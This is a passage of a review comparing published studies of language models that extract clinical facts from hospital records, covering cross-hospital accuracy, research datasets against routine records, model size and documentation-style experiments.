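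Keloth, Selek and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models for Social Determinants of Health Information Extraction*, also fine-tuned LLaMA. They labelled notes from the Harris County Psychiatric Center, UT Physicians, Beth Israel Deaconess and the Mayo Clinic for 21 social factors that affect health. When trained and tested on the same collection, the model had an F1 above 0.9 for finding which factors a note mentioned and above 0.84 when it also had to give the value of each one. The team reported "remaining obstacles" when they moved a model from one collection to another. How staff documented social factors, and how often, varied substantially between hospitals, types of note and groups of patients. The team responded by merging all four collections and training on them together, which requires the kind of labelling that prompting is supposed to avoid.

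### Prompted against trained in one health system

In *Universal Abstraction*, Microsoft researchers Wong, Preston and colleagues (2025) compared a prompted model with a trained one. They built a prompt template with slots for a field's definition, its permitted values, the official rules and the patient's notes. The rules for cancer fields run to hundreds of pages, so the team used GPT-4 to summarise the parts that applied to each field. GPT-4 also condensed each patient's notes into a summary in date order. The team didn't train the prompted model on any labelled records, although some prompts included snippets to show how a rule worked.

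The records came from Providence, a large health system in the western United States, and the reference standard for cancer stage was its cancer registry. The trained model had learned from the records of 23,438 Providence patients. Both models then abstracted the records of 2,918 others, with these accuracies:

| Field | Trained model | Prompted GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Pathological T | 55.0% | 75.4% |
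| Pathological N | 62.4% | 75.8% |
| Clinical T | 58.6% | 51.4% |
| Clinical N | 91.0% | 86.4% |
| Cell type | 80.9% | 74.3% |
| Detailed tumour site | 71.7% | 68.6% |
| Average of all nine fields | 77.9% | 79.1% |

The prompted model leads only because of one field, pathological T. Without it, the trained model is ahead by 80.8% to 79.5%. Coming that close with no labelled records is still a strong result for prompting, particularly for a hospital that has none. Wong and colleagues point out that the trained model had an advantage because it could learn the habits of Providence's own registrars. At another health system, those habits might not help, or might do harm, and the prompted model should then do better than the trained one. A comparison at another health system would be the most useful, but the team tested both models only at Providence.

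The prompt worked better with some models than others, which shows that a good template can't make up for a weak model. On the simpler task of finding a patient's performance status (a score for how well they manage daily activities), GPT-4o had an F1 of 99.4%, Mixtral 80.5% and Llama 2 24.9%. These models are old now, and a current one would probably do much better than Llama 2 did.

### Many hospitals, one score

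In *Phenotyping Prostate Cancer in a National Health System Using Large Language Models*, Dykstra, Tsao and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B or GPT-4o to extract 30 facts about prostate cancer from reports written between 1999 and 2025 at more than 130 US Department of Veterans Affairs facilities. They refined their prompts over several rounds and included a few worked examples in each prompt. The study does not show how well the models performed at individual facilities.

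Pathology reports gave the models little trouble. They counted the tissue samples in a biopsy correctly in 98% of reports and the samples containing cancer in 95%. Precision for cancer spread varied with the type of scan:

| Scan | Precision, spread to lymph nodes or bone |
|---|---|
| PSMA PET/CT, which uses a tracer that binds to prostate cancer cells | 97.9–100% |
| CT | 88.0–90.3% |
| MRI of the pelvis | 84.2–86.4% |

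Dykstra and colleagues attribute the lower figures mostly to ambiguous wording in the radiology reports. An enlarged node on a CT scan may or may not contain cancer, and radiologists often call it "suspicious" or "indeterminate". Cancer registrars have written rules for such words, such as the Summary Stage rule for "enlarged", and a prompt can include them. But the rules don't show how much doubt a particular radiologist meant to express. Some of the difference between scans could also come from prevalence.

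Hospitals probably differ in how much of this wording they produce. Tufts radiologists called white matter spots "non-specific" where Mayo radiologists named a condition. If one hospital's radiologists hedge twice as often as another's, a model will have lower precision there, even with the same prompt and the same kind of patient. The Veterans Affairs records would be a good place to check this, but Dykstra and colleagues pool the results from all the facilities. The confidence intervals imply test sets of only about 100 reports for the biopsy and MRI facts, less than one report per facility. The researchers also wrote the prompts for reports from this system, so we can't tell from the scores how well the prompts would work outside it.

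### Records from other hospitals

Patients often receive care from more than one provider, and a model that reads only one provider's records will miss some of it. Wong and colleagues call this a notable limitation of their study. Cancer registrars can consult other providers' records, but the models had only what was in Providence's system, so a model could be marked wrong over a fact missing from the records it was given. At UNC, Fuchs and colleagues avoided the problem by including only patients who were diagnosed and had their first course of treatment within the system. This is a fairer test of how well a model reads records, but it leaves out patients who moved between a local hospital and a cancer centre.

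In the Stanford study *Fully Automated Abstraction of Longitudinal Breast Oncology Records*, Dickerson, McClure and colleagues (2026) prompted four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to abstract the records of 100 patients with breast cancer. The records had a median length of about 3,100 pages, so software first searched each one for relevant passages and passed only those to the model. The best model agreed with the reference standard, oncologists' own abstraction, for 99% of patients on whether the cancer had come back and for 91% on its clinical stage.

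The team then ran the same software and prompts, unchanged, on 97 young patients whose records other researchers had abstracted by hand. The two best models each found 13 recurrences, against 11 in the manual data. One disagreement was the human abstractor's mistake and one was the models'. The models' mistake was on the shortest record. Stanford doctors had written nothing within seven years of the recurrence, and the only notes about it came from an outside hospital and were not in the database the software searched. Dickerson and colleagues call this an external cohort, but the records were still Stanford's, so it tested the models on different patients at the same hospital.

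The 100 original patients were treated at Stanford's main academic campus and an affiliated community practice, but the main results combine the two settings.

### When experts disagree

A lower score at one hospital may mean that the reports there are harder for anyone to interpret. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, the study of Dutch, English and Czech reports, lets readers check this, because for most of its tasks several people labelled the same reports before they settled on an agreed answer. All three institutes were university hospitals: Erasmus in Rotterdam, Leeds in England and Masaryk in Brno. The researchers tested 15 models. These are the scores of the best model for each task, with the agreement between the people who labelled the reports:

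| Task | Language | Best model | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver tumours | Dutch | 0.95 | One annotator only |
| Bowel cancer spread to the liver | Dutch | 0.89 | One annotator only |
| Brain scans for dementia | Dutch | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Melanoma | Dutch | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Soft-tissue tumours | English | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Sarcoma | Czech | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Soft-tissue tumours | Dutch | 0.70 | 0.68 |

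Among the tasks with more than one annotator, the models did best on the one where annotators agreed most and worst on the one where they agreed least. The correlation between the two columns is about 0.9, but this is a rough figure because there are only five tasks.

Soft-tissue tumours are the most useful case here, because the task was the same at two hospitals. The best score was 0.76 on 300 English reports from Leeds and 0.70 on 327 Dutch reports from Rotterdam. Human annotators also agreed less on the Dutch reports, by 5 points, so most of the gap could come from the reports themselves or from how the annotators at each hospital understood the task, rather than from the models having trouble with Dutch or with Rotterdam's way of writing. The comparison can't separate the effect of language from that of hospital, and a different model scored best at each hospital.

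In three of the five tasks the model's score is higher than the human agreement, which seems to say that it did better than the experts. It doesn't, because the columns compare different things. The researchers scored the models against the agreed answers, but the annotators against each other. Suppose two annotators are each right on 88% of yes-or-no questions and make their mistakes independently. They will agree with each other on

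0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12 = 79%

of questions. A model that is right on 82% would beat this figure while being worse than either of them. To show that a model matches the experts, researchers need to score each expert against the agreed answers too.

The study also suggests that prompting needs some local work to perform well. Instructions alone were the best prompt in only 6 of 105 combinations of model and task. The most successful approach was a prompt graph, which splits the task into a series of smaller questions, each depending on earlier answers. It raised scores by about 13% on average, but people had to design a graph by hand for each task. Other prompts contained one or three examples that somebody had to label. This is far less work than labelling thousands of records, but a hospital without anyone to do it should expect results closer to the lower scores.

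### Two hospitals, two kinds of note

Researchers sometimes combine records from two hospitals to make a test more varied, but this makes it hard to compare the hospitals. In *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026) gave 46 models the same prompt and asked whether each of 29 conditions was present in a note. They combined 180 notes from the NIH Clinical Center, the US government's research hospital in Maryland, with 200 from Beth Israel Deaconess. The best models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, had an F1 of about 72%.

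For the open models, precision didn't differ significantly between the two hospitals after adjusting for condition, note length and model features. This is mildly encouraging, but the two sets of notes differed in other ways too. The Maryland notes were doctors' first assessments, while the Boston notes were discharge summaries and about 50% longer. A medical student labelled the Maryland notes and a trainee radiologist labelled the Boston ones. Each note was labelled only once, so a difference between the two readers could have hidden a difference between the hospitals or created one. The Boston notes are also available to researchers as a public dataset, so some of the models may have been trained on them.

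The mix of conditions also varied, with deficiency anaemia present in 41% of the Boston notes and 8% of the Maryland ones. GPT and Claude models had an F1 of about 93% for high blood pressure but about 77% for drug abuse, so a hospital's overall score would depend partly on which conditions its patients had.

Scores for single fields can reveal problems that an average hides. *Llama 3.1 405B Is Comparable to GPT-4 for Extraction of Data* covers reports on thrombectomy, an operation to remove a clot from an artery in the brain after a stroke. On 30 reports from a second centre, Llama 3.1 405B entered 92.1% of 840 items correctly and GPT-4 90.5%. One of the models made no mistakes on half of the 28 fields, but it got the time of groin puncture, when the doctor first enters the artery, right in 14 of the 30 reports. A failure limited to one field could come from how the centre's doctors record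 that time, in which case one more line in the prompt might fix it. A smaller model, Llama 3 70B, was 2.5 points more accurate with German instructions than with English ones.

### Academic against community hospitals

None of these studies compares a recent model's accuracy at academic and community hospitals. The direct comparison is missing, and the nearest thing to it is the Yale study of heart procedures. In *Automated Identification of Complex Percutaneous Coronary Intervention from Cardiac Catheterization Reports*, the researchers asked three open models whether a report described a percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI), in which a doctor opens a narrowed heart artery through a thin tube, and if so whether it was a complex one. They give approximate accuracy for the main teaching hospital in New Haven and for the two smaller sister hospitals, labelled BH and LM:

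| Question and model | New Haven | BH | LM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was it a PCI? Llama 3 70B | 95.5% | 97.1% | 100.0% |
| Was it a PCI? BioMistral-7B | 60.7% | 38.2% | 78.3% |
| Was it a PCI? Meditron-7B | 39.3% | 59.6% | 20.9% |
| Was it complex? Llama 3 70B | 88.2% | 75.6% | 77.7% |

Llama 3 70B recognised a PCI almost every time at all three hospitals. The two small medical models, BioMistral and Meditron, were erratic, and BioMistral did best at the hospital where Meditron did worst. A prompted model can therefore vary between hospitals as much as a trained one if it isn't good enough at the task.

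On the harder question, Llama was more than 10 points less accurate at both smaller hospitals. The share of complex procedures can't explain this, because it was about 22% at each hospital. A program that always answered "not complex" would therefore have scored about 78%, and Llama was no more accurate than that at BH or LM. The notes from New Haven were longer and may have contained more of the details that make a procedure complex. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that open models did better on longer notes. However, the reference answers could have been less reliable at the smaller hospitals. Llama 3 70B also dates from 2024, so a current model might not show the same gap.

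These are also three hospitals in one health system, which is a weak stand-in for academic and community hospitals in general.

Testing at a second hospital is still uncommon in some fields. *Systematic Review of Large Language Models and Natural Language Processing* covered 65 studies of stroke care and found that 94% had no external validation and that most were limited by retrospective, single-centre designs.

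Several of the teams above have, or very probably have, records from both kinds of hospital, but their test sets are too small to split by hospital type. The Indiana notes average about 15 per emergency department, and Stanford's 100 patients were spread over two settings. The exception is Providence, where Wong and colleagues' test set for cancer stage has 2,918 patients, which may be enough to score the larger and smaller hospitals separately without labelling more records.

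## Research datasets compared with routine records

Routine records, meaning records as they stand in a hospital's system, are hard to obtain from several hospitals, so many researchers test models on invented cases or on research datasets that someone has already selected, cleaned and labelled. Scores on invented cases usually overstate how well a model will perform on routine records, sometimes by a wide margin. Research datasets vary more in this respect, and the best-known one is in some ways harder than a hospital's current reports.

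### Invented cases and real reports

In *Agent-based large language model system for extracting structured data from breast cancer*, Hart and Bergamaschi (2026) tested seven models on both research data and routine records. The researchers, from the Mayo Clinic and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, turned the College of American Pathologists' breast cancer forms into a list of 229 fields. For each field, their software searches for set patterns to find the relevant passage, then a prompted model matches the passage to one of the permitted answers.

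The artificial test had 864 short cases. The text contained a correct value for the field in 445 of them and no correct value in the other 419, where the model should have entered nothing. The real test used 90 synoptic reports from one institution, in which clinical experts marked 6,651 values, about 74 per report. All seven models were at least 93.8% accurate on the artificial cases, and the best reached 99.0%. On the real reports, they found 61.8% to 87.7% of the marked values.

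Those two ranges measure different things, recall and accuracy. The experts marked the values that appeared in a report but not the fields that were absent, so nobody could tell whether a model's extra entries were wrong, and only recall could be scored. Accuracy on the artificial cases also counts a field as correct if it is left blank when the text has no answer, so a program that never entered anything would have had 48% accuracy and zero recall.

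The choice of measure can hide a lot. Suppose a form has 229 fields and a report fills 74 of them. A model that finds 87.7% of the 74 values, and correctly leaves 99.5% of the other 155 fields blank, is right on

(0.877 × 74 + 0.995 × 155) / 229 = 95.7%

of the fields, although it has missed one value in eight.

Hart and Bergamaschi also give each model's recall on the artificial cases, which allows a fairer comparison:

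| Model | Accuracy, artificial cases | Recall, artificial cases | Recall, real reports | Fall in recall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.0% | 97.8% | 87.7% | 10.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 98.0% | 96.4% | 83.7% | 12.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 97.2% | 95.1% | 77.6% | 17.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 96.9% | 94.7% | 77.3% | 17.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 96.0% | 93.3% | 70.4% | 22.9 |
| Phi-4 14B | 95.0% | 92.0% | 67.3% | 24.7 |
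| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.8% | 90.2% | 61.8% | 28.4 |

The fall is slightly smaller than the 11 to 32 points the researchers calculated by comparing accuracy with recall, but it is still large. The seven models ranked in the same order on both tests, so the artificial cases were useful for choosing a model but predicted its performance poorly.

The wording of the artificial cases probably explains part of the gap. One reads "Additional Findings: Atypical ductal hyperplasia", and the answer is the words after the colon. Others contain leftover text from the program that generated them, such as "nan", which marks a missing value. Pathologists, by contrast, may write "invasive ductal carcinoma", "infiltrating ductal carcinoma" or "IDC" for the same finding. With a full report, the software also has to find the right passage first, and any failure to do so counts as the model's error. The published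 examples of errors all come from the artificial cases, so it isn't clear how much each cause contributed.

Some of the fall may come from the reference standard, because Hart and Bergamaschi don't say how often their experts agreed. Their artificial results are also inconsistent. They mention 21 false positives for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which would mean a specificity of 95% on 419 negative cases, but they report 99.5%. Neither problem is big enough to explain a fall of 28 points. All 90 real reports were synoptic, which ought to be the easiest form for a model, so recall might be even lower at a hospital with many narrative reports.

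Researchers at Lausanne University Hospital in Switzerland found an even wider gap within one hospital's letters. In *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital* (2026), they inserted two invented sentences, some distance apart, into each of 250 French discharge letters. One sentence named a dinosaur, Jackson, and the other said that Jackson was purple. Another 250 letters had no dinosaur. They asked six models what colour the dinosaur was, and the best had an F1 of 99.8%.

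The models also had to find side effects of cancer immunotherapy, such as colitis or thyroid inflammation, in 400 real discharge letters. The best macro-averaged F1 was 0.35. A few rare side effects may account for part of the low score, because macro-averaging weights each side effect equally. But a passing mention of colitis is also harder to spot in a medical letter than a planted fact about a purple dinosaur, and the model must judge whether the treatment caused the colitis. Retrieving the planted fact shows only that a model can read a document of that length.

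### What The Cancer Genome Atlas contains

Datasets made from real records avoid the problem of artificial wording. For example, pathologists wrote the reports in The Cancer Genome Atlas during routine care. In *TCGA-Reports*, Kefeli and Tatonetti (2024) describe how they turned these reports into a text collection, keeping 9,523 of the original 11,108.

The dataset is tidier than a hospital's own records. It excludes patients with more than one report, non-primary tumours, and scans too poor to read. It also omits more than 100,000 lines of clinic-specific headings and other text irrelevant to the diagnosis, over a tenth of the text. Testing a model on this dataset therefore never requires it to choose between two reports on the same patient, and exposes it to less of each hospital's documentation style.

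Besides scanning errors, some reports contain the pathologists' own spelling mistakes. Kefeli and Tatonetti removed forms made up largely of tick boxes, including some synoptic ones, because their method could not process them. The dataset therefore underrepresents the format that is easiest to abstract.

Many Atlas reports are also older than the general adoption of synoptic reporting, as Loeffler, Reitsam and colleagues (2026) point out in *SCRIPT*. They used software to count how many reports on three cancers mention the items that matter for a patient's outlook:

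| Item mentioned in the report | Colorectal (582 reports) | Stomach (411) | Liver (361) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T category | 99.8% | 100% | 93.4% |
| N category | 99.8% | 100% | 85.0% |
| Whether the specimen's edges are free of cancer | 53.8% | 47.0% | 33.5% |
| Invasion of small lymph or blood vessels | 9.5% | 6.3% | 2.2% |
| Mismatch repair status | 4.1% | 1.7% | 0% |

Mismatch repair status shows whether a tumour has lost the ability to correct copying errors in its DNA, which affects the choice of treatment. The counts are rough because the software may have missed some mentions. Even so, testing a model on Atlas reports gives plenty of evidence about how well it finds the T category and very little about how well it finds mismatch repair status. A hospital with up-to-date forms needs more evidence about mismatch repair status, since the T category is usually easier to find.

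Research collections that draw on many hospitals often contain old reports and poor scans. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract Prognostic Pathology Features in Ewing Sarcoma* uses reports in English and French that hundreds of North American institutions submitted to clinical trials over 21 years. The text that software recovered from the scans contains stray symbols and typing errors. Such variety can still be useful for training, as it probably was for the cancer-stage models tested at Columbia.

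### The same software on public and local reports

Chow and colleagues' software scored 92.0% at its own hospital in Taiwan and 77.5% on the 242 Atlas reports. The Taiwan figure averages 192 fields across ten cancers, counting a field separately for each cancer, and the Atlas figure averages about 124 fields across six. Both come from running the model many times on each report and taking the majority answer. The separate runs in Taiwan averaged 90.8%, which is closer to what a hospital would get from running the software once.

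Chow and colleagues attribute most of the gap to information missing from the Atlas reports. Older breast cancer reports often omit hormone receptors, and few reports name the edition of the staging manual that the pathologist used, which leaves some stages uncertain. The correct entry for an unmentioned item is a blank, but the model sometimes fills in a value. It also did this with colorectal reports from the home institution, a minority of which lacked mismatch repair results.

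Chow and colleagues identified 13 of the 51 field names as affected by such gaps. Without those fields, accuracy on the Atlas rose to 88.0%, four points below the home score. But they removed the fields only from the Atlas average. Distant metastasis, the least accurate field at home at 16.4%, has the same problem with missing evidence as one of the 13. Removing the matching fields from both averages would probably have raised the home score too, leaving a gap wider than four points.

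The 88.0% figure is the better guide for a hospital whose pathologists fill in every item. If they often leave items out, 77.5% is the better guide, because invented entries are real errors that a registrar would have to find and delete. There is fairly good evidence that the reports are at fault. Chow and colleagues ran three other systems on the Atlas, including a set of hand-written rules and a commercial language model, and all of them did worse on the same fields.

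The Atlas was the easier test at two earlier steps. The software first decides whether a report describes the removal of a cancer, and it was right on 99.6% of Atlas reports but 95.7% of the Taiwanese reports. It then identified the organ correctly in 98.8% of Atlas reports and 96.9% of the Taiwanese ones. The Taiwanese team had deliberately included about 200 reports that the software should reject, such as those on biopsies and benign conditions. The Atlas has few of these because the project collected confirmed cancers. A hospital's incoming reports would look more like the Taiwanese set.

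In a second comparison, accuracy was slightly higher on the local reports. Tripathi, Waqas and colleagues (2026), in *Using Consensus-Based Reasoning and Large Language Models to Extract Structured Data*, had several models extract the same facts, such as tumour type, stage and grade. Three other models then judged each answer against the report, and the software combined the results into a final answer. Average accuracy was 84.9% on more than 6,100 Atlas reports and 88.2% on 510 reports from Moffitt Cancer Center, a specialist hospital in Florida.

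This 3-point difference is weak evidence that the two sources differ, because the Atlas reports covered ten organ systems and the Moffitt reports only brain, breast and lung, and accuracy varied by about seven points around each average. The scores were also assigned by the three judging models. When pathologists checked 138 of the Atlas reports, they agreed with the tumour type in 99% of them, whereas the automatic score for that field was 88%. These two figures aren't quite comparable, because the automatic score is an average over the separate models and the pathologists probably saw the combined answer.

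In an earlier version of the study, *Employing Consensus-Based Reasoning with Locally Deployed LLMs for Enabling Structured Data Extraction*, pathologists agreed with 87.6% of the cancer stages from the Atlas and 92.4% of those from Moffitt. The automatic scores differed in the same direction, though again the cancers were different.

In an interview for *AI Tackles Pathology Report Complexity* (Allerton, 2026), Ghulam Rasool, one of the researchers, offered as a reason that pathologists at one institution report more consistently than pathologists at many. That may hold for most fields, but biomarkers, the laboratory markers that guide treatment, were harder, with an accuracy of 70.6%. Marilyn Bui, a pathologist and co-author, said in the same interview that biomarker results can appear in comments, tables, later additions or a separate molecular report, and can refer to several specimens.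 The 88.2% for Moffitt therefore describes accuracy on the facts that pathologists record most predictably.

Routine data can also make a model look more accurate than it is when the reference standard has gaps. *A Secure, Scalable Large Language Model–Based System (CIDER) for High-Throughput Clinical Data* (2026) covers 2,073 recent pathology reports from several Hungarian cancer centres. The model entered the correct T category in 95.6% of scored reports and the correct N category in 92.4%. The researchers scored only patients whose category was recorded in the hospital database used as the reference, which had no T category for 54.8% of patients and no N category for 76.6%. If people left fields empty because the reports were unclear, the scored reports were clearer than the rest. The 95.6% also excludes the T categories that the model proposed for 713 of the 1,136 patients without one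 in the database.

### Whole records at two heart centres

In all these pathology tests, the model read one report at a time. For most registries, an abstractor has to read the patient's whole record, where the same fact may appear in many places. *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, by Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026), tests models on this harder task, using two national heart registries and unprocessed records from two academic centres.

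The researchers began with a pilot on three patients at the first centre. For each of 168 questions, a model listed every document that might contain the answer. Questions about medical history and risk factors had an average of 89 possible sources per patient, compared with about 15 for questions about demographics. The model judged that it could answer a question from fewer than half of the 89. The average number of sources for a history question ranged from 25 in one patient's record to 157 in another's. Experienced abstractors used the results to decide which documents the model should read for each kind of question.

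The main test covered 25 patients at the second centre, 232 questions and 4,214 answers. It produced the figures of about 98% for agreement between abstractors and 89.6% for the model's accuracy. The abstractors, both certified, answered every question before seeing any of the model's output. These are the model's averages for the 157 questions with at least 20 answers:

| Type of question | Questions | Average accuracy |
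|---|---|---|
| Whether a drug was given or an event occurred | 62 | 96.1% |
| Whether the patient has a condition | 41 | 94.9% |
| Administrative details | 18 | 93.7% |
| Laboratory and physical measurements | 10 | 90.1% |
| Clinical interpretation | 22 | 76.6% |
| Timing of events | 4 | 62.0% |

The model answered 61 of the 157 questions correctly in every case, including whether the patient had diabetes or high blood pressure. But it gave the right reason for the patient's visit to the catheter laboratory in only 12% of cases and the right arrival time in 20%. A triage nurse, an ambulance crew and a ward nurse can each record a different arrival time, and the abstractor has to know which one to enter in the registry.

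The 62% average for timing comes from only four questions and about 100 answers. The model scored 60%, 80% and 88% on the three questions other than arrival time, so arrival time lowers the average considerably. For three of the four questions, the model also received the patient's whole record, while for most questions on other topics it received a selection. The amount of text, as well as the difficulty of timing, may therefore have lowered the average. However, one of the three questions with the whole record was the procedure's start time, which the model got right 88% of the time.

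Matheson and colleagues doubt that people also find the interpretation and timing questions hard, because the abstractors agreed so often, but they did not record agreement by type of question. A rough calculation supports them. The abstractors disagreed on 2% of 4,214 answers, or about 84. Even if all of these disagreements were on the 26 interpretation and timing questions, which had at most 650 answers, the abstractors would have agreed on about 87% of those answers, still well above the model's average of 74%. The calculation cannot show whether this holds for timing questions alone, because all 84 disagreements could have been among their 100 answers.

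The model was instructed to decline when it was unsure, but it declined only 43 times (1%). It declined more often on timing questions (4.9%) than on questions about drugs and events (0.2%), but still far less often than it was wrong. It answered the arrival question for every patient. A hospital that had a registrar check only the questions the model declined would have missed nearly all the errors.

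Matheson and Castillo work for Carta Healthcare, which carried out the study and whose abstractors wrote the reference answers. The two senior researchers, both at Stanford, advise the company. Carta supplies abstractors as well as software, so a result in which people beat a model working alone suits its business. The study used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, with an older and smaller model, Claude Haiku 3.5, for the simpler questions. Stronger models have since appeared, and the study didn't test whether they narrow the gap on interpretation and timing. Both centres were academic, so the study also doesn't show how scattered the same facts are in a community hospital's records.

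### Cancer registry fields and dates

The North Carolina study has a much larger sample of 5,939 patients, with a median of about 36,000 tokens of text each even after the researchers narrowed down the documents. The best models had an F1 of about 0.8 for Summary Stage, tumour grade and the side of the body affected, and about 0.77 for fields with many more possible codes, such as the exact site of the tumour and the number of lymph nodes examined.

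The models again did worst on dates. The best ones gave the exact date of diagnosis or first treatment for about 55% of patients, and a date within 30 days of the registry's for about 85%. Fuchs and colleagues suggest that the date is often in the data attached to a report, not in its text. The better models also tended to give only a month or a year when they couldn't find an exact date, which counted as wrong. A date within 30 days may be accurate enough for finding patients who could join a clinical trial, but a registrar has to enter an exact date.

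Real use could be harder than this test because the researchers used a date filter that removed many of the wrong dates a model might have chosen. They also excluded patients treated partly elsewhere, who are probably common at community hospitals that send people to a cancer centre for surgery or radiotherapy.

Accuracy also differed between easy and hard questions about the same pathology reports. Chow and colleagues' software correctly identified whether any lymph node contained cancer in 100% of reports for nine of the ten cancers and in 98.6% for the tenth. Its count of all the nodes was correct to within one in 96.0% of colorectal cancer reports but only 45.5% of oesophageal cancer reports, possibly because pathologists list the nodes in many separate groups in oesophageal reports. In the Hungarian study, accuracy was 99.5% for the patient's sex but 78.1% for tumour size, although 87%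 to 89% of the sizes were within 10 mm of the reference.

The model scored 87.5% on tumour type in that study, partly because the marking was strict. If the database listed "adenocarcinoma" and the model entered the more specific "pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma", the researchers counted the answer as wrong.

### What size of model a hospital needs

Hospitals that cannot send patients' records to an outside company, because of the law or their own policy, have to run models on their own computers. The memory of those computers limits the model's size, which is measured in parameters. The large university hospital in Lausanne had three older graphics processors and considered no model above 24 billion parameters (24B). A small hospital may have less hardware.

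Evidence on whether model size matters is mixed. In Hart and Bergamaschi's test, DeepSeek-R1 14B found 77.6% of the values in real reports and the 70B version found 70.4%. They conclude that size doesn't predict performance, but this comparison is weaker evidence than it seems because the two versions have different base models. DeepSeek built the 70B version on Llama 3.3 70B, which came last in the same test, and the 14B version on a model from Alibaba. The result does show that the choice of base model can outweigh a fivefold difference in size, which is somewhat reassuring for hospitals with limited equipment.

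At North Carolina the two smallest models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 12B, did much worse than the others. They often returned codes that don't exist and tended to guess more. But OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b came close to the 120B version and to the commercial Claude Sonnet 4.5 on most fields. It beat the 120B version on the tumour's site and the number of nodes examined, though its F1 was about 20% lower for the side of the body. About one in four of the 120B model's attempts to return an answer in the required format failed, so the team had to change the prompt to finish the study.

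Chow and colleagues also chose gpt-oss-20b. In a pilot, it was faster and more accurate than two slightly larger open models. It ran on a single workstation graphics card with 48 GB of memory and took 40 to 70 seconds per report. On single-answer fields in the Atlas reports, it scored 77.0%, against 75.2% for OpenAI's commercial GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-5.4 mini was better at lists, with an F1 for lymph node groups of 0.69 against 0.59. The paper's discussion section gives somewhat different figures for this comparison, but gpt-oss-20b is still ahead on single-answer fields.

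A 20B model can therefore be enough for many fields, but size doesn't guarantee it. Mistral Small, at 24B, was one of the models that did badly on immunotherapy side effects in Lausanne. Differences in task, language and model age could all have contributed, and no common test was used across the studies to separate them. All of these models are also older than those a hospital could install today.

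An American community hospital may not have to use a small model. The heart centres reached Claude through a secure cloud service that kept the records under the institution's control, and a smaller hospital could sign a similar contract. At North Carolina, though, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost about 45 times as much to run as the open models, often for modest gains over gpt-oss-120b. Hart and Bergamaschi put the cost of their own system at 5 to 50 cents a report, plus the cost of engineers to maintain it and experts to label reports for testing. A small hospital might find the engineers and experts harder to get than the computing.

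## Experiments that change the documentation

A model's lower score at a second hospital could come from differences in patients, wording, rules or reference standard. An experiment can separate these causes. For example, a researcher could replace the sentence about two positive lymph nodes in the report on the invented colon cancer patient with "LN 2/18" and ask the model for the stage again. The patient and the correct answer stay the same, so any change in the model's answer beyond its usual variation between runs comes from the wording.

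Researchers have edited notes in several ways, and have also kept the notes the same while changing the instructions. Changes in wording and layout reduce the stronger models' performance only slightly when the answer is in one place, but more when the model has to compare or count entries across a record. Written definitions of what counts as a "yes" had one of the clearest effects, and hospitals can change these definitions themselves.

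### The same vital signs in three formats

Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?*, took the vital signs of 200 patients from MIMIC-IV, each with one to 50 sets of measurements, and wrote them out in three formats. The first was a list of labelled fields, and the second was a fixed sentence with full names and units. The third imitated real notes. They found 2,300 passages in patient notes that gave all five vital signs, blanked out the numbers, and filled in the MIMIC patients' numbers, so one entry might read "BP: 120/80" and the next "blood pressure of 120 over 80".

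They put 1,624 questions to 17 models. These are the accuracies of three of the stronger models on the labelled list and on the note-style text:

| Question | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up one value | 100% → 98.8% | 100% → 96.3% | 99.6% → 96.3% |
| Calculate from one or two sets of values | 97.3% → 93.5% | 96.7% → 92.5% | 96.0% → 92.2% |
| Find when a value peaked or crossed a limit | 86.7% → 72.2% | 95.3% → 83.0% | 93.7% → 79.4% |
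| Count how often something happened | 78.6% → 62.2% | 82.6% → 71.6% | 73.6% → 61.7% |

Switching from the list to the fixed sentence changed these models' scores by less than two points, so prose itself was not the difficulty. Smaller models lost more on the note-style text, even on simple questions. The score of UltraMedical, an 8B model trained further on medical text, fell from 89.6% to 66.3% on looking up a value.

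To find the cause, Nguyen and colleagues went back to the fixed sentence and changed one feature at a time, using only the counting questions:

| Change to the fixed sentence | GPT-4.1 mini | Qwen3 8B, reasoning mode | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1% | 82.6% | 43.8% |
| Abbreviated names | 80.8% | 81.1% | 33.3% |
| No units | 81.8% | 82.1% | 39.8% |
| Abbreviated names and no units | 79.2% | 80.6% | 30.8% |
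| Different order | 81.9% | 82.1% | 43.7% |
| Different punctuation | 81.1% | 82.1% | 39.3% |

They conclude that abbreviations and missing units are the main causes of error. That fits the result for Gemma, which lost 13 points when both changed. But GPT-4.1 mini lost only 3 points from the same changes and more than 10 between the fixed sentence and the note-style text, so something else must account for most of its drop.

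Length may explain some of the fall, since the note-style text was nearly three times as long as the fixed sentences and kept whatever words stood between the vital signs in the original notes. Faulty text may also have contributed. The researchers checked 100 samples by hand and found 96 correct. If 4% of entries are faulty, a patient with ten entries has a 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or 34%, chance of at least one faulty entry. This affects counting more than questions about a single value, because a count depends on every entry. Some faults would not change the answer, so faulty text can't explain the whole fall, but it makes the 11 to 16 points lost on counting an upper estimate of the effect of style.

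The abbreviations were also easy, because "BP" and "HR" appear often in every model's training data, whereas a hospital's private shorthand may not appear at all. *Neurosymbolic Alignment for Physiologically-Safe Clinical Language Models* (2026) describes a harder test on 500 clinical scenarios. The researchers replaced drug and disease names with ambiguous shorthand of the kind institutions use, and in separate runs reordered the sections or removed 30% of the test results, other illnesses and other drugs. The shorthand lowered the scores most for every method they tried. All three changes together lowered their own model's score by 6.6 points. The score measured whether the model responded safely, so the size of the drop doesn't carry over to abstraction, but the ranking of the three changes might.

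### Copied and templated text

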